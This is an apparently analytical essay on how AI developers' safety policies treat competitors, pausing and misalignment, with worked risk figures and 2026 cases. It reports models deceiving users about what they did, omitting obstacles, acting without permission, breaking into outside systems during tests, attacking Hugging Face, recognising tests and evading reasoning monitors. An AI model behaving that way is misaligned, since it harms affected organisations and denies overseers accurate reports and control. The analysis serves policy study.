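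Alexander's 1% is a reasonable guess for tests that run alongside other work, but it is little help in estimating how much a delay would set a company back. A $25 million test may be a small expense for a company, but fixing the problems the test finds could delay the model's release by two months. Some fixes, such as those that stop reward hacking, bring benefits that make up for the time and money they take.

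A short delay uses up a modest part of a large lead. In November 2026 Anthropic put off its next big training run by at least six weeks. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size, and a pause of a year or two would use up all of it.

But a country's lead isn't the same as a company's. Anthropic might hold a model back for six weeks and stay well ahead of DeepSeek while falling behind OpenAI or Google. Whether that adds to the danger depends on how careful OpenAI and Google are compared with Anthropic, so knowing the gap with China isn't enough to answer the question.

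Governments can also extend the lead. Anthropic argues in a policy essay about 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. If export controls keep that lead large, American companies can slow down for longer without losing it.

### Karnofsky's case against promising to pause

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and in 2023 he helped METR develop the idea of such policies. He has a large financial interest in the company, since he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But his argument is not only that pausing would cost Anthropic money.

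Karnofsky thinks the old policy could have forced Anthropic to stop development for years. People generally took it to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached certain abilities, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without halting or nearly halting development. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the thresholds, because admitting that they had would have had such serious consequences. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

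Karnofsky doubts that one company pausing alone would prompt governments to act, because there may be a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He expects that if Anthropic stopped during that period, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks that a company in the lead is more credible when it proposes that everyone stop.

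He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating. In his view, some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. He would still prefer an industry-wide pause to going ahead with high-risk systems, and he thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances. But he doesn't want Anthropic to promise one in advance, because he doesn't trust anyone to specify those circumstances now.

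Anthropic's old policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival was already going ahead without them and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was small. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous abilities first, even when its own contribution isn't small. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to act on it, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on.

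The displacement argument has a problem whether or not a rival already has an equally dangerous model. If a rival has one, the careful developer has little lead left to protect. If no rival does, the developer that goes first creates a new danger and must justify it by predicting what a rival would have done later.

Mowshowitz also expects the new position to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. "Someone worse will do it" could become an excuse for almost any risk. In the break-even condition, Anthropic's example might raise *q*, even if its restraint would have raised *q* too.

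The critics don't all want the old policy back. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and argue for a general pause. Others agree with Karnofsky more fully. The researcher known as davidad argues that slowing down voluntarily made sense in 2024, when it might have led to an international agreement, but that racing is the better choice in 2026.

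Karnofsky gives strong reasons not to promise an open-ended pause that could last years. Those reasons apply much less to a delay of a few weeks to fix a flaw the company has just found, because a short delay needs no advance promise and gives rivals little time to overtake the company.

### Pausing only if others do

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, drew a similar distinction in 2023. He thought that a long, well-enforced global pause, including limits on making new chips, would reduce the risk significantly. But he thought the effect of pausing large training runs only in the West was ambiguous. Development might move to countries with laxer rules, and chips would keep piling up during the pause, so progress could be faster when it ended.

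Christiano thought a company could defend continuing at 2023's level of risk if it had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to greater danger. But he expected good safety policies to require much longer pauses if alignment turned out to be very hard, and he wanted governments to enforce them internationally.

Amodei's position has changed more. In September 2026, he wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could learn so much from current models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

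Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

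Some rivals responded with support. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. These replies are weak evidence of what the rivals will do, but they count a little against the view that every competitor would take advantage of a slowdown. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits. Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

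In November, Amodei repeated that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he worried about authoritarian states. But he also called for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

On 6 December, Anthropic's CEO wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global pause that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, with democracies restricting China's access to technology and China limiting its own development because AI threatened the Communist Party's power. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable.

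Amodei is willing to slow Anthropic down alone but refuses to have America pause alone. These positions are consistent if the slowdown is shorter than America's lead over China. American companies might still be ahead after a six-week delay, but not after a two-year one.

Misalignment is only one of his reasons for opposing an American pause. He would also object to the power that a Chinese company's AI system, even a perfectly obedient one, would give the Chinese government. The break-even condition leaves this concern out because it counts only catastrophes caused by misaligned systems. Armstrong and colleagues include it as enmity. In their model, more enmity leads to less safety, because a country that regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster has a reason to accept almost any risk to win.

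*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Such controls could lengthen the American lead and give American companies more time to be careful. But Beijing's reply suggests they could also make China less willing to join the agreement that Amodei says a pause requires. How much each effect matters depends on whether an agreement was ever likely.

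### Refusing whatever rivals do

Some people don't think a company is justified in endangering the public just because a competitor would. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes his charge that both companies are "gambling with our lives". People haven't agreed to bear this risk, and a company doesn't gain their consent by pointing to a rival. Mowshowitz thinks there is a reasonably strong case that a decent person doesn't put everyone's survival at material risk, whatever others do.

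If displacement is real, following this principle can increase the total risk. Suppose a careful developer could go ahead at a 5% risk or withdraw, and withdrawing would raise the rival's risk from 10% to 20%. The total risk would be 14.5% if the developer went ahead and 20% if it withdrew. Someone who cares only about how many people survive would tell it to go ahead, but someone who thinks a company is responsible mainly for the dangers it creates could still tell it to withdraw and blame the rival for the remaining risk.

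But the principle also protects against a mistake that careful calculation can lead to. Three developers might each have a 5% risk that they could cut to 1% by slowing down. If all three did so, the combined risk would fall from 14.3% to 3%. If each is convinced that it is the most careful and that the other two would take advantage, none of them slows down. At least two of them must be wrong about being the most careful, but each has a financial incentive to keep believing it.

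## Do developers' safety policies treat the two risks differently?

If the reply is right, a company could reasonably relax some of its safeguards against misuse in response to a rival's conduct, but hardly any of its precautions against misalignment. Most published policies don't make that distinction. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses about competitors can apply to both risks, and Google DeepMind's come closest to separating them.

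### How Anthropic's clause changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its rules because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", not merely because the competitor had somewhat weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues quote its example of a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely unless someone stopped it. Even then, AI had to be useful for stopping it, and Anthropic would first consult government authorities.

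Version 2.0, from October 2024, set a much lower bar. It let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. It said that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

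Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the clause. It opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause was in a footnote. Many people took the commitment as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

The clause made no exception for misalignment and applied to any threshold, including the one for AI that could do an entry-level researcher's job, where Anthropic thought the main danger was sabotage by the AI itself. But Anthropic's reason for the clause doesn't work for sabotage, because a rival's misaligned model would usually do little to reduce the risk added by Anthropic's own. The policy still didn't rule out using the clause for sabotage, though a strict reader might conclude that Anthropic could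 never have done so. Anthropic would have decided for itself whether its contribution to the risk was small.

Once a model crossed the researcher threshold, the old policy also required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main misalignment risks and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had. Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

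Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no entry-level researcher threshold and does not require an affirmative case. Williams and Freund note that a similar "strong argument" for safety now appears as an industry-wide recommendation, at a higher capability level.

The new version also reversed the default. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from less strict safeguards and adopts stricter ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic made the change because it worried that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It has revised the policy four times since, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current.

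### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on a table of four dangers. For each danger, one column gives Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. Another column gives more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | Does it expect to meet the industry-wide standard? |
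|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Keep its filters, access limits and security at least as strong as they are | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Help with new kinds of such weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | It doesn't say |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Yes, but without a guarantee |
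| AI that automates research | Record and check all critical AI development work, test alignment, research better security and get outside reviews | It expects to lead the industry but can't guarantee safety |

For known kinds of weapons, the industry-wide standard calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For misaligned systems, it calls for a strong argument that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A developer can at first rely mainly on its models being incapable of such sabotage. As the models improve, it will probably also need internal controls and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people.

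Anthropic expects to meet both of these standards by itself, although one concerns misuse and the other misalignment. It doesn't say the same about the standards for new kinds of weapons or for AI that automates research. The standard for automated research covers both risks, because a developer would have to argue that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models either don't have dangerous goals or are unlikely to act on them.

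So the line between Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations to the industry depends more on what Anthropic thinks it can achieve alone than on the type of risk. Security is the clearest example. For the two harder dangers, the policy recommends roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against states stealing the weights. Anthropic used to present that level as its own commitment, but now presents it only as a recommendation to the industry.

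Anthropic's firmest promises are about misuse. For weapons, it promises specific protections with a minimum strength, such as filters at least as strong as its first ones. For misaligned systems, it promises to report on the danger, and it expects to control that danger but doesn't promise to. We might expect the opposite, because a filter is less valuable when attackers can switch to another model, while a check on one's own model keeps most of its value.

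This is probably because companies know how to build filters and test how often people get around them, but nobody can guarantee that a very capable model is aligned. The policy warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

A company that can't promise a result can still promise to take specific actions. Anthropic could, for example, promise not to let a model do large-scale research on its own until outside reviewers have examined the evidence that it is safe. Williams and Freund suggest that, without waiting for competitors, it could also commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or require board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. Amodei reports that Anthropic has since begun working with the outside evaluators it promised to let into the company.

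The table treats the two risks differently in one respect. How much security it recommends depends on which capable attackers aren't covered by credible industry-wide safety rules. Companies that all follow such rules wouldn't need to guard their models against one another. The standards for misaligned systems don't refer to other companies. But under the security rule, a careless rival is a reason for more security because it might steal the model, whereas under the 2024 clause it was a reason to do less.

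### When a rival's conduct would make Anthropic wait

An appendix to version 3.4 commits Anthropic to respond to competitors in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
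- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will at least match their overall reduction in risk. It will delay as needed until it does.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

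None of these commitments distinguishes misuse from misalignment. They also don't cover the case raised in the objection about Chinese labs, where a close competitor has weak safeguards. The second commitment requires evidence about all competitors, so a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from it.

For misalignment, this makes the commitment depend much more on what rivals do than the benefit of a delay does. Suppose a delay would cut the risk from Anthropic's own model from 5% to 1%, and one rival then abandons its safeguards, raising the rival risk from 1% to 10%. If the delay itself doesn't make rivals more dangerous, it would still lower the total risk by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 before the rival's change. The commitment would no longer apply, even though the delay would still have about nine-tenths of its original benefit.

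Anthropic could still choose to wait. The policy says that in situations the appendix doesn't cover, Anthropic would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer, but this leaves the decision to the company when the time comes.

It is unclear whether the first two commitments already apply. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly largely because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

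*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

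The appendix covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the models expected in the investor filing could bring it into force if they are close. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models these are or when Anthropic expects them. Even if they are close, OpenAI and Google build models of similar ability, so Anthropic would have trouble showing that no competitor would soon catch up. It would also need strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor that did. Anthropic could therefore be right that it has met the threshold and still have no obligation to delay.

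The policy also restricts how Anthropic may use comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on its small marginal contribution, its risk report must cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits there are, if any, in continuing;
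- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

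These rules, too, cover both risks. They would be especially useful for misalignment, because Anthropic would have to explain in writing how someone else's misaligned system made its own more acceptable. But they would take effect only if Anthropic concluded that the industry-wide risk was high, and in February it rated that risk very low.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, didn't mention marginal risk relative to competitors. The version of April 2025, still the latest when Williams and colleagues reviewed it that October, allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

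- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The clause covers every category of danger the framework tracks, including weapons, hacking and AI that can improve itself. But a company that applied the first condition honestly could rarely weaken its precautions against misalignment, because almost all of the extra risk from its own system would add to the total. To do so, OpenAI would have to judge that the increase was not "meaningful", and the clause sets no threshold for that.

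OpenAI would also find it harder to confirm that a rival was careless about misalignment. It can test a rival's filter by sending the rival's model dangerous requests, but it can't see how that rival monitors the agents working on its own code. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may keep some safeguards confidential, and that a model's behaviour may not reveal them all. OpenAI could easily conclude that a rival had no comparable precautions just because it couldn't see them.

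In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a sentence to its Frontier Safety Framework saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025. The new version of the framework says that "certain mitigations" lose much of their social value unless the whole industry uses them, but the passage doesn't list them or say whether they include precautions against misalignment.

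Google DeepMind recommends security levels for its models, but says it may adjust them if a model isn't meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also believes its security recommendations will work only if the entire field follows them. This makes sense for theft, since a criminal gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. But good security can also stop a misaligned model from copying itself out of the company, and that remains valuable however many other models are available.

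### Policies based on what a model adds

The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 have no separate clause about weakening safeguards. They account for competitors earlier, when the company decides whether a model is dangerous. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives would-be attackers significant help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Both companies measure what a user gains from a model, so these comparisons are mainly about misuse.

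Meta's test is the strictest about what counts as dangerous. A model reaches its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this creates a loophole. If two companies release equally dangerous models, a terrorist could use either one, so neither is necessary and neither counts as critical. A misaligned system that caused a catastrophe by itself could still count, because that catastrophe wouldn't have occurred without it. Meta's test might therefore happen to separate the two risks quite well, but Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

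| Policy | What a rival's conduct can affect | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | The safeguards it requires at any threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it must delay, and how it justifies going ahead | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its safeguards in any category it tracks | Yes | Yes, but the conditions make it hard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security levels, and other measures it doesn't name | Yes | Unclear |
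| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical | Yes | Not if its own system causes the harm |
| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | How much danger a model adds | Yes | Not addressed in the comparison |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory was the only Chinese organisation among the 13 with a published framework in October 2025. Williams and colleagues don't list it among those that compare risk with competitors, but their list may be incomplete, since they say "at least six" do. DeepSeek has since published a policy, which also covers loss of control.

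The European Union also hasn't settled the question. Companies can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with its AI law. The Code treats security measures, such as protecting weights from theft, separately from safety measures, such as changing how a model behaves. Williams and colleagues think the Code lets companies compare their security risks with those of open models, but are less sure that they may do the same for safety risks. Most precautions against misalignment would probably count as safety measures, so a company can't assume that European rules let it relax them because of a competitor. But filters against misuse are safety measures too, so the Code doesn't separate misuse from misalignment either.

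### How much is there to weaken?

A competitor clause can weaken only what a company has promised, and companies had already promised little about loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

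Measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies typically described open research questions instead of precautions they would take. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change in safeguards has made the risk unacceptable. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development.

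The low scores partly reflect how new these policies are. They measure written commitments, not what companies do, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. But a company could have scored 54% by adopting, on each point, the best practice already found in any of the 12 frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could lead the companies to weaken their standards together. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen, one sudden and one gradual.

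In the sudden version, one company drops its safeguards and the others follow to avoid falling behind, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, safeguards cut attackers' success rate from 10% to 1%, and precautions cut each model's chance of causing a misalignment catastrophe from 5% to 1%. Suppose also that attackers all switch to a model without safeguards if there is one, and that the misalignment risks are independent.

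| What the companies do | Attackers' success rate | Chance of a misalignment catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All five keep their safeguards and precautions | 1% | 4.9% |
| One drops them | 10% | 8.7% |
| All five drop them | 10% | 22.6% |

If five companies drop their safeguards one after another, the first does all the damage from misuse, but the other four do most of the damage from misalignment. So a clause that lets a company match a careless competitor might do little harm if it applied only to misuse, but a great deal if it also applied to misalignment. Even for misuse, the clause would do some harm in practice, because some attackers don't switch to the least protected model. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would limit how far its safeguards could fall, but they could still drop to just above the lowest standard.

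The gradual version is risk creep, in which several companies each accept small increases and nobody adds them up. Suppose all five companies let their misalignment risk rise by half a percentage point a year. After four years, each model's risk has gone from 1% to 3%, and the total has gone from 4.9% to 14.1%. A company that compared itself only with its competitors would find itself no worse than any of them.

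Williams and colleagues think both versions are plausible unless a government or regulator steps in. Courts might also discourage companies from weakening their safeguards. A company that recognised a risk and guarded against it, then relaxed its safeguards because a competitor did, would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

They compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. A developer whose misaligned system caused a catastrophe by itself would usually have an even weaker defence, because its own precautions could have prevented the harm.

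## What happened when developers held models back over alignment concerns?

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of a new model, Anthropic disclosed that its staff used a model it had no plans to release, and Anthropic postponed training another. A misaligned model can do harm during training and testing, while staff use it, and after release, so these decisions reduce different parts of a developer's own risk.

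### Release, internal use and training

Keeping a model from customers stops it from deceiving them or damaging their systems. It also removes the model's easiest way to sabotage research at other AI companies or distort decisions in governments, two of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic listed in its August 2026 Risk Report. The other six, such as corrupting the training data of later models, start mainly inside the company and remain possible if staff keep using the model.

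Keeping staff from using the model closes most of those routes too, but the developer still has to run the model to test it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' real systems without authorisation. In all four, Anthropic was running hacking tests built by the same partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Because the break-ins happened during Anthropic's own testing, withholding the models from customers would not have prevented any of them.

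A developer can eliminate all danger from a model only by not training it. Delaying training postpones the danger, and reduces it only if the developer uses the time to make the model or its surroundings safer.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, with one percentage point from use by customers, three from use by staff, and one from training and testing. The risk from rivals' models is 10% and doesn't change.

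| What the developer gives up | Own risk left | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0 points |
| Release | 4% | 0.9 points |
| Release and internal use | 1% | 3.6 points |
| Training the model at all | 0% | 4.5 points |

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic also argues in its August report that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use, partly because outside use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative. The risk of misuse comes mostly from outside use, since most would-be attackers can't reach a model that is kept inside the company.

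### OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Such an agent might tell a programmer that it had run tests it never ran, or send a customer's files to an outside service to finish a job faster.

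Zeff reports that GPT-6.1 was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes how OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. By scrapping GPT-6.1, OpenAI gave up an upgrade to a month-old product, a much smaller sacrifice than having nothing new to sell.

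The decision concerned release, and OpenAI kept developing later models that it expected to be even more capable. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said development should be safe inside the company as well as when a model reaches users. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the models did, including their written reasoning. An evaluation that can block internal use reduces the risk from staff using a model, while canceling its release does not.

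GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, less than two months after its planned October debut. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

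OpenAI scrapped a model that was less aligned than its predecessor and released another that was roughly as aligned. This suggests that OpenAI used its previous model as an important baseline, though it may also have applied fixed limits. Comparing a model with its predecessor helps catch a decline in alignment, but a more capable model can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves just as often, because it can do more damage each time.

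The new test scores are also harder to trust. According to the system card (the safety document OpenAI published with the model), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test might behave well for that reason alone, so OpenAI can't be sure how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary work.

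Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. By 9 November Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2* as its most capable model for cybersecurity and life sciences research, though only vetted organisations could get it. OpenAI released another model within weeks, so we can learn little from this about how much a longer absence would have hurt it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so it may face that disadvantage again.

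### Anthropic keeps Model 2 inside

Anthropic revealed Model 2 on 14 August in its Risk Report, which described the company's models as they stood on 15 July. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had then released. It was only about 1.5 points ahead on an index of general ability, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. Its lead was larger on a test built from 449 real research and engineering problems at Anthropic, where it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. 吕 (2026) reports in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* that Anthropic estimates a system able to fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

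Accounts differ on why Anthropic held the model back. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the decision to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic said in its report only that it did "not currently have plans to release this model externally". The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions of models it routinely trains without intending to release them. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might have been too specialised or too dangerous to release, or that releasing it might have helped competitors catch up.

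Anthropic's own explanation is the best evidence available, and it doesn't mention alignment. The company may have had other, undisclosed reasons. But Model 2 is weak evidence that developers hold models back over misalignment, even though people have described it as an example.

A developer can make heavy use of a model it has not released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Withholding the model from customers gave no protection against a hidden aim passing to its successors through that data.

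A developer can also mistakenly treat outsiders as internal users. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use accidentally turned off Anthropic's filter against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors, 吕 reports. The setting also turned off record-keeping, so normal monitoring missed the mistake through some 133 million exchanges. A later review found no evidence of misuse. The failure was in a misuse safeguard and didn't involve Model 2, but a company that relies on keeping a model internal needs to know who counts as internal.

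Chinese developers were moving quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on the day Anthropic published the report, and Moonshot had already released Kimi K3. But four days after the report, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on models over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. One analyst told Axios that if Anthropic didn't commit to a pause while others slowed, it would probably be first to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

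### From "very low" to "low"

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It had disclosed three of the four break-ins on 30 July. Days later, according to 吕, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations during a test. The institute had removed the model's safeguards and given it internet access.

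As Mowshowitz explains, the report's individual claims would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Anthropic did not conclude that its models had dangerous goals. Mowshowitz agrees with the choice of rating, although he finds several of the arguments behind it weak.

The August rating was higher than the February one even though it excluded honest mistakes, which the February rating had counted. The models had also changed, from Claude Opus 4.6 to the much more capable Mythos 5 and Model 2.

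Much of the August argument depends on a claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. If they aren't good at it, a model that tried to cause serious harm would probably leave traces, so finding none is reassuring. Finding none means much less if the models are good at hiding misbehaviour, which Anthropic lists as a possibility among the limitations of its assessment. It also lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

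An outside review offers only a partial check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers with that little access can find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, but they can't directly check whether its monitoring catches what it should.

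Anthropic didn't slow down broadly in response to the higher rating. According to the report, most of the danger comes from internal use, so restricting what Model 2 could do for Anthropic's researchers would have addressed that danger more directly than keeping the model from customers.

### Delaying the training itself

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that the delay was not caused by a security incident or a credible concern about one, and that Anthropic would extend it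 if necessary. Smaller-scale research continued.

OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks that summer, including some of Astra's, in response to an accident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls but held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on tasks. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. The reporter Seetharaman notes that Astra itself had not taken part in the attack.

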